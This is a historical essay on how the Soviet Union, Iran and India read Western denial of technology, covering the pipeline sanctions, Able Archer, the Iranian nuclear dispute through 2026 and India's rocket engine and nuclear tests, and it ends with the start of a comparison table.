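The sharpest dispute over technology in those years was between the United States and its allies. Western European companies and banks had agreed to help build a pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe in return for gas. European governments wanted the jobs and a supplier outside the Middle East. The Reagan administration thought the pipeline would make Europe dependent on Moscow and earn the Soviet Union hard currency. The pipeline's compressor stations needed large turbines, which British, West German and Italian firms were to build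 around rotors from the American company General Electric.

On 13 December 1981 Poland's government, under Soviet pressure, imposed martial law to crush the Solidarity trade union. On 29 December Reagan announced sanctions against the Soviet Union, including a ban on American exports of oil and gas equipment. The ban held up General Electric's rotors, but the French company Alsthom could make them under an American licence. On 18 June 1982 Reagan therefore extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American firms and to foreign companies using American licences, including under contracts they had already signed.

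European governments were furious. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister and usually Reagan's closest ally, said that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". The French foreign minister said that the United States had declared something like economic warfare on its allies. European governments noticed that the United States was still selling grain to the Soviet Union. France ordered a French subsidiary of the American firm Dresser to deliver its compressors, and Britain ordered British companies not to comply with the American ban. Washington then barred the companies that shipped equipment from buying American oil and gas technology.

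The new US secretary of state, George Shultz, spent the autumn negotiating an end to the dispute. On 13 November 1982 Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions. He said the allies had agreed to study jointly their trade with the Soviet bloc, to sign no new gas contracts during the study, to strengthen CoCom and to review the credit they gave Moscow. France said the same day that it was not a party to any such agreement. The Soviet Union built the line using both European and Soviet turbines, and gas reached Western Europe in 1984.

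Soviet leaders could see that the sanctions were a punishment for events in Poland and that Washington could not enforce them. Reagan backed down while martial law was still in force, so they did not have to give anything up to end the sanctions. On the scale of readings, the affair counts as an unfriendly act by a sender whose allies were helping the target.

### Searching for signs of a nuclear strike

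During this dispute, the KGB was running Operation RYAN, named from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". Its officers abroad collected possible signs that the United States had decided to strike first. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, date the planning to 1979. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced the operation in May 1981, seven months before the pipeline sanctions, so the sanctions cannot have prompted it. The tightening of controls after the invasion of Afghanistan also came too late to have done more than add to fears the KGB was already studying.

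The KGB's 1984 checklist, *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack*, is the best evidence of whether its officers counted technology controls as a warning of attack. It covers politics, the armed forces, intelligence, civil defence and the economy in great detail. Officers were to look for a crowded car park at the White House, former presidents arriving in Washington, blood donation campaigns, museums closing for supposed repairs and the mass slaughter of livestock. No entry concerns export controls or refused licences. The closest entry is a significant change in how Western banks and insurers handled trade with socialist countries. It appears next to the transfer of bank assets to Switzerland, so the KGB probably regarded it as a sign that bankers expected war.

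A list for spotting the last days before a war would leave out thirty-year-old rules, so the controls' absence from it does not show that they played no part in Soviet fears. They may have contributed indirectly, through a KGB computer model. Business Insider, citing a declassified American review, reports that the KGB used the model to analyze more than 40,000 pieces of military, political and economic data for situations in which declining Soviet power might tempt the United States to strike. The controls could have lowered the Soviet score by widening the country's technological lag.

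Andropov described American aims in terms close to containment. In 1981 he told Erich Mielke, the East German minister of state security, that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war". He said it wanted enough military superiority to declare checkmate without fighting, though he added that he might be wrong. But Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, later wrote that Andropov was probably the only Soviet leader he served who believed an attack could come at any moment.

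Andropov and his colleagues talked about missiles. NATO planned to deploy American Pershing II missiles in West Germany from late 1983, and Andropov said they could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes, compared with thirty for missiles launched from America. The Americans gave the Pershing II's range as 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow, but Soviet specialists put it at 2,500. Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister, called the missiles weapons for a "decapitation strike", an attack that kills the leaders before they can order retaliation.

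American forces were also probing Soviet defences. In the spring of 1983 three carrier groups exercised in the Pacific, and navy aircraft flew a mock bombing run over an island that the Soviet Union held and Japan claimed. Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire that March and soon afterwards announced a plan for missile defences. The CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* attributes Soviet fears partly to the memory of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941, and notes that the Kremlin also played up the danger for domestic purposes.

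### The dispute over Able Archer

In November 1983 NATO staffs rehearsed the steps for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. It came at the end of Autumn Forge, a series of manoeuvres that by Soviet count involved 300,000 people. Historians disagree about how close the exercise came to provoking a Soviet strike.

The National Security Archive (2018), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, argues that the danger was serious. Viktor Yesin, then an officer in the Soviet missile forces, recalled that his unit and other nuclear units went on combat alert. He also said he was confident that Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, was in the protected command post at the climax. British and American intelligence reported that Soviet forces moved nuclear weapons to the units that would deliver them and stopped nearly all flights except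 reconnaissance. A secret American review concluded in 1990 that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger".

Sceptics can quote many of the same people. Yesin also said that his colleagues knew it was an exercise, though they could not rule out a strike, and that 1962 had been tenser. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior general staff officer at the time, did not remember the name Able Archer and felt no immediate threat of war. Andrian Danilevich, a military strategist, said that the KGB exaggerated what it did not understand. In May 1983 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had told the Politburo that the Americans would not use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason, and that their allies opposed a first strike. The last head of the KGB dismissed RYAN as mostly window dressing. Its administrators were slow to set up a new division to run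 it, and did so in 1984, after the supposed peak of the crisis. By August 1986 the KGB's *About Results of Intelligence Activities to Note Indicators* (1986) was attributing unusual activity among Western leaders mostly to the Soviet Union's own peace proposals.

The surviving Politburo minutes do not mention the exercise. The National Security Archive responds that Andropov, then the Soviet leader, was gravely ill and made important decisions from his hospital bed. That is plausible, but the strongest evidence is still missing. Ustinov did warn in *Pravda* on 19 November that NATO exercises were becoming hard to tell from a real deployment for attack. He published the warning three days before the West German parliament voted on the Pershings, so it may have been meant for German readers. But a confidential Soviet military journal repeated it in February 1984, when there was no vote to influence.

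The alert was probably a precaution by officers who thought an attack unlikely. The National Security Archive itself finds no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent. RYAN could have made a mistake more likely, because officers abroad had to report alarming signs even when they did not believe them, and Moscow responded to the reports by asking for more. East Germany's spy chief, Markus Wolf, wrote that analysts needed to check constantly whether the signs amounted to a real crisis.

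### Why containment was the usual reading

The Soviet Union produced its own oil, steel and weapons, so CoCom did not leave it running down a stock of a vital import, as the 1941 embargo had left Japan. Most of what CoCom withheld would have improved future factories, and existing ones could run without it. Philip Hanson, in a study that *Hard Then, Harder Now* calls authoritative, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. But the Soviet Union lost ground slowly, so its general staff faced no date by which it had to fight. Grain was the Soviet import most like Japan's oil, and other countries were willing to sell it.

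The Soviet Union also grew used to the controls. Members shortened the lists in the 1950s, granted exceptions in the 1970s and tightened controls again in the 1980s, so Soviet buyers had reason to expect any tightening to be temporary. Copeland's theory predicts that a target with such expectations will tolerate considerable restrictions. Since Western governments refused sales in quiet years as well as tense ones, a refusal was weak evidence that they planned to attack. The expansion of the list after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan was mainly a sign of Washington's anger over the invasion.

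Some Soviet leaders blamed their own system for the technological gap. Leslie Gelb, an American journalist, recalled Ogarkov telling him in 1983 that the Soviet Union would never catch up in modern arms without an economic revolution, and perhaps a political one. A general who held that view had little to gain by attacking the countries that refused to sell the Soviet Union computers.

Nuclear weapons also made it pointless for the Soviet Union to fight before it fell further behind. In the model of Arvia and Belmark, if war cost Arvia more each year than the share of the prize it could win, fighting would be worth less than nothing, and Arvia would wait however fast that share was falling. But nuclear weapons also gave each side a reason to fear a surprise attack. The Pershings frightened Soviet leaders in a way that a refused machine tool did not, because a missile that could kill the leadership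 in minutes threatened the deterrent that made falling behind bearable.

Deterrence explains less about the early 1950s, when the embargo was at its strictest, the Korean War was under way, and the Soviet Union had only a few bombs and no reliable way to reach American cities with them. The explanation for those years has to rest more on the economic self-sufficiency that Stalin boasted of and on the large army he kept in Europe.

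## How did Iran read the denial of nuclear technology, and was it right?

Iran lost its foreign nuclear suppliers in 1979 and 1980, partly by its own decision. Under the Shah, it had ordered two power reactors at Bushehr from the German firm Kraftwerk Union. It had also signed fuel contracts with the United States, Germany and France, lent France a billion dollars, and bought an indirect 10% share in Eurodif, a European uranium enrichment company. The revolutionaries who overthrew him saw all this as a costly Western imposition. Ayatollah Khomeini said the unfinished reactor buildings could store wheat, and the transitional government abandoned the nuclear contracts, according to Vaez and Sadjadpour's *Iran Nuke Odyssey 2*. Kraftwerk Union said it had cancelled the Bushehr contract itself after a default, according to MEES's *Kraftwerke Union Seeks Permission to Finish Bushehr Nuclear Plant*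 (1991).

The Western refusals came after Iranian militants took the staff of the US embassy hostage in November 1979. Washington stopped supplying fuel for the research reactor it had provided to Tehran in the 1960s, and other governments held back machinery that Iran had already paid for. Iran was still listing these grievances thirty years later, in a letter that appears in *Communication datée du 1er mars 2010 reçue du Représentant permanent* (2010), from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Iran complained that an American company had kept more than $2 million for fuel it never shipped, that Germany had stopped making the Bushehr fuel when it was about 70% finished, and that France was still holding 50 tonnes of Iranian uranium. Iran did not mention its 1991 settlement with France, in which it recovered $1.6 billion and gave up any claim to Eurodif's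 output.

In the mid-1980s, at war with Iraq and short of electricity, Iran revived its nuclear programme, but the United States pressured every supplier Iran approached. According to Sheikh Hassani's *Energy demands*, this pressure stopped a Spanish company from finishing Bushehr in 1990, the Italian government seized eight steam condensers in 1993, and the Czech firm Skoda dropped its talks in 1994. Argentina halted the shipment of a small reactor in February 1992. China withdrew offers of a research reactor, two power reactors and a uranium conversion plant. In January 1995 Russia agreed to complete Bushehr and to negotiate over a centrifuge plant, but President Yeltsin dropped the centrifuges after meeting President Clinton that May, according to *An Assessment of Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Gerardi and Aharinejad 1995).

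The UN Security Council turned the refusals into a general ban. In July 2006 it told Iran to stop enriching uranium. Iran refused, and that December the Council barred all states from supplying the enrichment programme. It tightened the ban in 2007, 2008 and 2010.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of the metal that splits most readily, above the 0.7% found in nature. Centrifuges do this by spinning uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift outwards. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers link them in chains called cascades. A power reactor needs uranium enriched to 3–5%, the Tehran research reactor just under 20%, and a bomb about 90%.

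In *Containing the Iranian Nuclear Crisis*, the former US diplomat Mark Fitzpatrick (2011) calculates that enriching uranium to 3.5% takes 72% of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and enriching it to 20% takes nine tenths. A plant that makes reactor fuel can therefore go on to make bomb material, which explains why suppliers refused Iran this technology more firmly than any other.

### Tehran's account

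Iranian officials argued in public that foreign supply could not be relied on. In a 2005 statement, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 12 September 2005 from the Permanent Mission* (2005), Iran referred to "25 years of deprivation and sanction" and said it had "no choice other than to depend on its own resources and manpower". Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, who became supreme leader in 1989, went further, regularly telling audiences that the nuclear dispute was a pretext and that Washington's real quarrel was with the Islamic Republic itself. On the scale of five readings, his is containment, with the added belief that Washington hopes the government will fall.

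A speech by Hassan Rouhani, then Iran's chief nuclear negotiator, is better evidence, because he was explaining himself to senior officials in Tehran and not to foreigners. In *Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier* (Rouhani, 2005), he recalled that Iran had tried hard to buy fuel technology in the late 1980s, mostly from the Soviet Union and China, but no country would sell. Iran then turned to the black market. It kept the work secret partly because it expected Western countries to cut off materials if they found out. Rouhani admitted that the secrecy had backfired and was "the root of all problems".

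He also told his audience that Iran had never wanted a bomb. But he pointed to Pakistan, which had built one against the world's wishes, and Brazil, which had mastered the fuel cycle, as proof that other countries come to terms with an accomplished fact. In a separate English extract (Rowhani 2004, *Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and the IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier*), he acknowledged that a country able to enrich to 3.5% can also reach 90%. So Iran's negotiator understood why suppliers were nervous. The speech is weaker evidence than secret minutes would be, because he was defending his own record and it later appeared in a Tehran journal.

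Rouhani did describe a time when Iran's leaders feared attack. In May or June 2003, when American troops had just taken Baghdad and the IAEA's board first formally discussed Iran, the leaders suspected a plan for sanctions "or even military operations". His explanation does not mention refusals to supply equipment, which Iran had by then faced for more than twenty years.

### The opposing account

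American and European officials argued that denial was a response to Iran's conduct. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. After nearly nine months of inspections, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) concluded that Iran had been developing centrifuges for eighteen years and had followed a "policy of concealment". For example, when inspectors noticed that 1.9 kg of imported uranium gas was missing, Iranian officials blamed leaking valves. They later admitted using the gas to test centrifuges in a Tehran workshop.

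Iran replied that its agreement with the IAEA obliged it to declare a plant only 180 days before introducing nuclear material. That is a fair defence of its silence about Natanz, which was still under construction, but not about the workshop, where nuclear material was already in the machines. At the time the IAEA had no evidence linking the hidden work to weapons. In 2011 it reported that Iran had run a structured programme of weapons research until the end of 2003, and that some of the work might have continued, according to NTI's *Iran Nuclear Overview*.

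Critics also doubted that Iran needed to enrich at all. Fitzpatrick estimates that buying fuel abroad is much cheaper for a country with fewer than about ten power reactors. Iran had one, at Bushehr, and Russia had promised to fuel it for its lifetime. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran* argues that the 2005 agreement with Russia removed any justification for enriching at home. An Iranian official could answer that Germany had also promised to fuel Bushehr but never delivered the fuel.

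The order of events supports each side for part of the period. The refusals of 1979 and 1980 were a punishment for the hostage-taking and a consequence of Iran's own cancellations. They cannot have been a response to secret centrifuges, because Iran did not decide to buy any until the mid-1980s. In the 1990s Washington acted on suspicion. Gerardi and Aharinejad surveyed Iran's known sites in 1995 and found no means of producing bomb material, but centrifuge parts from the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's network were arriving in those years, so the suspicion was better founded than the public evidence suggested. The UN bans were plainly a response to enrichment, since the Council had first asked Iran to stop.

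Refusals sometimes led Iran to build facilities its opponents liked even less. China cancelled the conversion plant in 1997, but Iran already had the blueprints and began building the plant itself two years later. Iran told inspectors that it had chosen a heavy-water reactor at Arak, a type well suited to making plutonium, because it had failed to buy a research reactor abroad. It gave that explanation only after the site had come to light, so it may not have been the real reason. The refusals did slow Iran's work on centrifuges, though. Iran received centrifuge drawings in 1987 and, by its own account to the IAEA, was still struggling to make reliable machines in the late 1990s. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007) records that a contractor later tried to order tens of thousands of magnets, but the suppliers cancelled.

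### The fuel swap of 2009–10

The American-built research reactor in Tehran makes isotopes for medical treatment. In June 2009 Iran told the IAEA that the reactor's fuel would run out in late 2010 and asked for help buying more. Only Argentina and France made that kind of fuel. Argentina had supplied the last load in 1993 but had since accused Iranian officials of involvement in the 1994 bombing of a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires, and France was more hostile to Iran's nuclear programme than the United States was. Fitzpatrick suspects that Iran expected a refusal and wanted it as an excuse to enrich to 20% itself.

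The Obama administration instead proposed that Iran send Russia 1,200 of its roughly 1,600 kg of low-enriched uranium. Russia would enrich it further, and France would turn it into three reactor loads of fuel. But 1,200 kg was also about what Iran would need to make one bomb. The news agency IPS traced the idea to Gary Samore, Obama's adviser on nuclear proliferation, who had suggested in 2008 that Iran ship its uranium to Russia so that Iran could not quickly build a weapon.

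In Geneva on 1 October 2009, Iran's negotiator, Saeed Jalili, accepted the plan in principle. When officials met in Vienna later that month to settle the details, Iran's ambassador asked for a simultaneous exchange in stages. France needed about a year to make each load of fuel and insisted that all the uranium leave Iran by the end of 2009.

Neither side could concede on timing without losing what it wanted from the deal. If Iran shipped its uranium first, it would spend a year with a quarter of its stock and no fuel, relying partly on France, which still held the 50 tonnes from the 1970s. If the exchange waited until the fuel was ready, Iran would keep producing about 120 kg a month. After a year it would have about 3,040 kg, and handing over the agreed 1,200 kg would leave it with 1,840 kg, more than it had when the talks began.

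Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, put forward a version close to the original plan. The United States, Russia and France accepted it. Iran said it needed time, and the proposal met opposition at home. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, usually the hardliner, wanted the agreement, but his rivals did not want him to get the credit. Ali Larijani, the speaker of parliament, called it a Western deception, the reformist Mir Hossein Mousavi opposed it, and the conservative Mohsen Rezai said Iran should keep 1,100 kg to bargain with. Fitzpatrick thinks Larijani's opposition was enough to turn Khamenei against it.

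The foreign minister, Manouchehr Mottaki, blamed Western newspapers for reporting that the swap was meant to delay an Iranian bomb, though Iran's leaders had known from the start that this was its purpose.

On 2 February 2010 Ahmadinejad said on television that Iran could wait four or five months for the fuel. His critics attacked him again, and the official transcript left the remark out. A week later, technicians at Natanz began enriching to 20% in a cascade of 164 centrifuges, without waiting for inspectors to adjust their monitoring. Iran's letter of 1 March described broken contracts as the root of its "confidence deficit" towards Western suppliers.

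In May 2010 Iran agreed with Brazil and Turkey to send 1,200 kg of low-enriched uranium to Turkey within a month and receive its fuel within a year, according to Iran Watch's *Iran, Turkey, and Brazil Reach Nuclear Fuel Agreement* (2010). This conceded the point about timing that had blocked the October plan. But Iran's stockpile had grown, so 1,200 kg was now only half of it, and Iran did not clearly say that it would stop enriching to 20%. France, Russia and the United States sent the IAEA a list of objections, and in June the Security Council imposed more sanctions.

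Iran's distrust was real, and Western governments had given it grounds. But the swap is poor evidence that they wanted to keep Iran backward, because they were offering to keep its reactor running. They also wanted to remove its quickest route to a bomb, and made little effort to hide this. Iran would have lost little by accepting if it wanted only medical isotopes, but a great deal if it also wanted to keep the option of a weapon. Rezai's 1,100 kg suggests that some Iranian politicians had that option in mind. FAS's *Twenty Percent Solution* concluded that the offer had "backfired", since it ended with Iran making the material that the United States had hoped to keep from it.

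### Sabotage and killings

While diplomats argued over the swap, the Stuxnet computer worm was making centrifuges at Natanz spin until they broke, probably destroying about a thousand. American officials later told reporters that the United States and Israel had built it. In an earlier case, in 2006, some fifty centrifuges blew up, and Iran's nuclear chief blamed tampering with imported power supplies. Denial made this kind of attack easier, because a country that has to buy through middlemen cannot easily check who has handled the goods.

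Assassins began killing Iranian scientists at the same time. A bomb killed the physicist Masoud Ali-Mohammadi in January 2010. That November, attackers on motorcycles killed one nuclear scientist, Majid Shahriari, and wounded another, Fereydoon Abbasi. Assassins killed two more men in 2011 and 2012. In November 2020 gunfire killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western intelligence services regarded as the head of the old weapons programme. Iran blamed Israel, which did not admit responsibility at the time.

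In March 2007 the Security Council adopted a sanctions list that included Abbasi and Fakhrizadeh, intending to freeze their assets. In 2010 an Iranian official could have seen it as a list of targets. It became harder to defend the earlier view that the West denied Iran technology to keep it weak but would otherwise leave it alone. Refused export licences were now one of several measures against the nuclear programme, and the others included killings.

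Even so, the refusals were not a sign of invasion. The officials who described Stuxnet to reporters said it was partly meant to persuade Israel that it did not need to bomb Iran. Sabotage can be a substitute for war or a first step towards it, and the target cannot tell which it is facing.

Iran's building work suggests that it had feared air attack for much longer. It put the Natanz plant under some 25 feet of concrete before the opposition group exposed it in 2002. It dug a second plant, Fordow, into a mountain near Qom and disclosed it only in September 2009, days before Western leaders announced its existence. The killings and the UN bans cannot explain the concrete at Natanz, which came before both. Whatever Iran made of the export controls, it had reason enough to prepare for bombing, because Israel had bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and Iraqi aircraft had hit Bushehr seven times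 during the Iran-Iraq war.

### From 20% to 60%

Iran suspended enrichment in November 2003, during talks with Britain, France and Germany, and resumed it in early 2006. From then until Israel and the United States bombed its plants in June 2025, enrichment rose under pressure and fell only under the 2013 and 2015 agreements, which limited it in return for sanctions relief. The figures for 2007 and for 60% uranium in 2025 come from the IAEA, and the totals for 2013 and 2025 are rounded.

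| Date | Centrifuges | Highest enrichment | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2002 | A few test machines | 1.2%, by Iran's account | Secret work in Tehran |
| November 2007 | 2,952 at Natanz | About 4% | Two rounds of UN sanctions |
| February 2010 | 164 used for the new level | Just under 20% | Collapse of the fuel swap |
| Late 2011 | First 696 at Fordow | Just under 20% | Sabotage and killings |
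| 2013 | About 19,000 installed | Just under 20% | Western oil and banking sanctions |
| 2016–18 | About 5,000 enriching | 3.67% | Limits of the 2015 agreement |
| April 2021 | A few hundred newer machines used for the new level | 60% | US sanctions and an explosion at Natanz |
| June 2025 | Roughly 20,000 installed | 60%, with 440.9 kg in stock | Eve of the Israeli attack |
| November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | No inspectors at the bombed sites |

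President Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the agreement's limits. Iran waited a year and then exceeded those limits step by step. It announced enrichment to 60% on 13 April 2021, two days after an explosion cut the power at Natanz. No Iranian reactor needed uranium enriched to that level. The move made sense as retaliation and as leverage in negotiations, and it also brought Iran much closer to a bomb.

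### Did the war prove Tehran right?

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. In twelve days they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. They argued that Iran was getting too close to a weapon. The IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme, but also estimated that Iran's 60% uranium would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further (Murphy, 2026, *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*). Israel also killed more than a dozen scientists, including Abbasi.

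Britain, France and Germany used a clause in the 2015 agreement to restore the UN sanctions in late September 2025, so the renewed bans cannot have warned Iran of the strikes that June. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger war.

An initial deal in June 2026 would have required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium while Washington waived sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The deal did not settle the conflict, and in late November the talks stalled over the uranium stockpile. Inspectors had still not returned to any of the sites bombed in 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) also reports that the IAEA did not know the exact location of Iran's newest enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran had declared the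 plant the day before the first Israeli strikes.

Iranian officials have a strong case that events proved them right. The United States spent decades pressing other countries not to sell Iran nuclear technology, then helped bomb the enrichment plants Iran had built without those sales. Iran accepted limits on its programme in 2015 and was keeping to them when the United States left the agreement. The attack of June 2025 came two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again. Iranian leaders had also seen Libya give up its nuclear programme in 2003 and NATO aircraft help overthrow its government eight years later. Reuters' *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the foreign minister, Abbas Araqchi, was asking for a deal "that would ensure there was no further war", an understandable request after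 two attacks in nine months.

The opposite case is that Iran's response did much to bring about the war. Israel and the United States justified both attacks by pointing to the nuclear programme, and Iran's decisions to hide plants and enrich uranium to 60% made their argument persuasive. The negotiator Hossein Mousavian said in a 2005 television interview, translated by the monitoring group MEMRI, that in August 2003 Iran had needed another year to finish its conversion plant. This made its diplomacy at the time look like a way to gain that year. The United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment in 2009 and bought its reactors from South Korea, and nobody threatened to bomb them. But it was also an American partner, which limits the comparison.

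From the mid-1980s onwards, Iran was right to read denial as containment, since Washington opposed even the civilian reactor at Bushehr. The claim that denial was always leading up to an attack is much weaker. The United States had its best opportunity to attack in 2003, when it had an army in neighbouring Iraq and Iran's secret plants had just been exposed, but it chose to support pressure through the IAEA. A war that began 46 years after the first refusals is weak evidence of the intentions behind them.

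Japan attacked in 1941 because its stock of oil was running down, whereas in 2025 the states denying Iran technology attacked because its stock of enriched uranium was growing and they expected it to be harder to stop later. Israel also had a temporary advantage, having badly damaged Iran's air defences and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah the year before. Denial had slowed Iran for decades without stopping it, and each thing Iran built in place of what it could not buy gave its enemies another reason not to wait. Iranian officials have drawn the opposite lesson, and by November 2026 they were raising the prospect of enriching to 90%, according to *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* (Stephen N R, 2026).

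## When did denial come to be read as preparation for attack?

Iran's leaders feared attack for reasons that had little to do with refused export licences. India is a good test of whether this was true elsewhere. Nuclear suppliers shut it out for more than thirty years on much the same grounds as Iran, and India, unlike Iran, went on to test nuclear weapons. Its governments resented the refusals and paid for substitutes, but they expected any attack to come from Pakistan or China.

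### India builds its own

India called its nuclear explosion of May 1974 peaceful. Canada, whose reactor had made the plutonium, stopped its nuclear help within days. In 1978 the new Nuclear Suppliers Group published common export rules, and the US Congress passed a law against selling reactor fuel to countries that did not open all their nuclear plants to inspectors. India refused, partly because the five recognised nuclear powers did not have to. The American-built power station at Tarapur, near Bombay, lost its fuel supplier, but France took over the deliveries a few years later.

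Indian engineers finished a half-built Canadian reactor themselves and then built more to the same design. India also developed its own supercomputer after Washington refused in 1987 to sell it a powerful Cray and offered a smaller one for weather forecasting. The Indian government set up a centre to design the computer, which produced a working machine in 1991. The substitutes came late and had limits. By 2008 India's reactors were running at about half their capacity for lack of uranium. This was the closest India came to running out of something vital, but nuclear power supplied only about 3% of its electricity.

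### The rocket engines

Indians still write most bitterly about a dispute over rocket engines. A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen and gets more thrust per kilogram of fuel than other engines. The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) wanted one to launch heavy communications satellites. Frontline, an Indian magazine, recounts that Japan refused to supply its engine, talks over an American one failed, and France asked for ten billion rupees, which India's finance ministry thought was too much. In 1991 the Soviet space agency Glavkosmos agreed to supply two engines and the technology behind them, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Russia Transfer of Missiles, Missile Technology and Submarines Reported by the Press*.

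The United States objected that the technology could help India build long-range missiles. It also said the sale broke the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement to limit the spread of rockets that can carry nuclear warheads. Neither India nor Russia belonged to the regime, though Russia had agreed to follow its guidelines. The Christian Science Monitor's *Indo-Russian Space Deal Draws US Ire* quoted S. K. Singh, a former Indian foreign secretary, asking what right the Americans had to say that "they will have missiles and nobody else will".

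According to Down To Earth's *Rocket row will delay space plan*, President Yeltsin suspended the transfer to India on 18 April 1992 under threat of American sanctions, but Russia promised ten days later to resume it. In May the United States banned trade and government contracts with the Russian and Indian space agencies for two years. A State Department briefing, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, adds that Washington had told both governments that ending the deal could allow it to waive the sanctions. India therefore knew which act had led to the sanctions and what might end them.

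Indian ministers showed little alarm. *Ban without teeth* (Down To Earth, 1993) described the science minister as "unperturbed" in March 1993, when Washington was reportedly considering a permanent ban. Russia gave way later that year and, under a revised deal, sent seven finished engines without the know-how to make them. India announced that it would develop its own. The Indian engine first flew successfully in January 2014, so the refusal probably delayed ISRO by many years.

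Indian writers disagree about the American motive. India Environment Portal's *Russia`s selfish volte face* (1993) attributes the cancellation to money. Russia's space chief, Yuri Koptev, had told a parliamentary hearing in Moscow that cancelling would remove a competitor from the launch market. He added that American goodwill was worth about $600 million to Russia and the Indian contract only $350 million. An Indian column reposted on QOSHE, *Rocket Politics* (2025), argues that Washington wanted to keep India out of the high orbits used for telecommunications and military satellites. The nationalist weekly Organiser calls the affair sabotage in *How US sabotaged Indai's space programme* (2023) and repeats a rumour that the CIA was assigned to stop the engine. The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) blames India's own space officials, arguing that they should have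 known the regime's rules before they signed.

These accounts range from trade dispute to containment on the scale of five readings. Even Organiser describes a plot against a space programme, not a plan to attack the country.

Indians had some reason to doubt the official explanation. The Wire Science notes that fuelling a cryogenic engine and loading it onto a rocket takes days, too long for armies that need missiles at short notice. Organiser says the United States had offered India the same technology at a higher price, which would further weaken Washington's security objection, but Frontline says only that the talks over the American engine failed. American officials could reply that the regime treats all launch-vehicle technology as potential missile technology.

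### "Nuclear apartheid" and the 1998 tests

India exploded five nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998). In the title, Singh was complaining about the unequal rules of the treaty under which five states may keep nuclear weapons and the other members may not. When he turned to India's security, he named the rise of China and continuing strains with Pakistan, and he described India as sandwiched between two nuclear powers.

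Vajpayee gave the same reasons in a letter to President Clinton, which the New York Times published within days. But he would hardly have told the leader of the main state behind the denial that he feared an American attack. India's conduct is better evidence. In 1988 it signed an agreement with Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear plants, and they have exchanged lists of those plants every January since 1992. Indian planners evidently worried about Pakistani aircraft. They also remembered that the United States had sent an aircraft carrier into the Bay of Bengal during India's 1971 war with Pakistan, but that was before the nuclear denial began, and Washington was supporting Pakistan. This evidence is indirect, and Indian cabinet minutes could still show that some ministers were more anxious about Washington.

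Some writers doubt that fear explains India's 1998 nuclear tests. Himal's *India doomsday clock* argues that India was safer in 1998 than ten years earlier because its relations with China, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka had improved. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* accepts that Indian leaders had come to see nuclear weapons as essential to security, but gives equal weight to the public's desire for international recognition. Technology denial probably strengthened that desire by constantly reminding Indians of their country's lower status.

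The United States responded to the tests with more sanctions, but it also opened private talks between Jaswant Singh and Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state. In Brookings' *Engaging India* (2016), Talbott traces the tests to "long-festering differences" between the two countries. A draft of a letter he meant to send Singh that August survives (*Letter, Strobe Talbott to Jaswant Singh*).

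In July 2005 President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed to resume civilian nuclear trade. India promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones and to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors, but it kept its weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rules in September 2008, and Congress approved the agreement weeks later. Indian communist parties tried to bring down the government over the agreement, objecting that it would tie India's foreign policy to Washington's. Some restrictions remained, and the Carnegie Endowment (2023) notes that the United States still presumed it would refuse satellite exports to India even after India had joined the missile regime.

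### The cases side by side

For each case, the table gives the most severe reading of denial that good evidence supports. It divides Japan, the Soviet Union and Iran into periods because their circumstances changed. Some entries are debatable, especially the one for Germany, which feared an embargo that nobody had yet imposed.

| Case | Most severe reading of the denial | Vital stock running down? | Substitute? | Military moves by the denying side? | Did the demand touch the regime or core territory? | Target already at war? | Private channel? |
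|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 1935–36 | Strangulation, if League members banned oil | Gold; oil only under a ban | American oil, German coal | British warships in the Mediterranean | No, Ethiopia | Yes | Yes |
| Germany, 1933–39 | Strangulation, in a future war | Foreign currency | Synthetic fuel, in part | Rearmament | No demand | No, but preparing for one | Yes |
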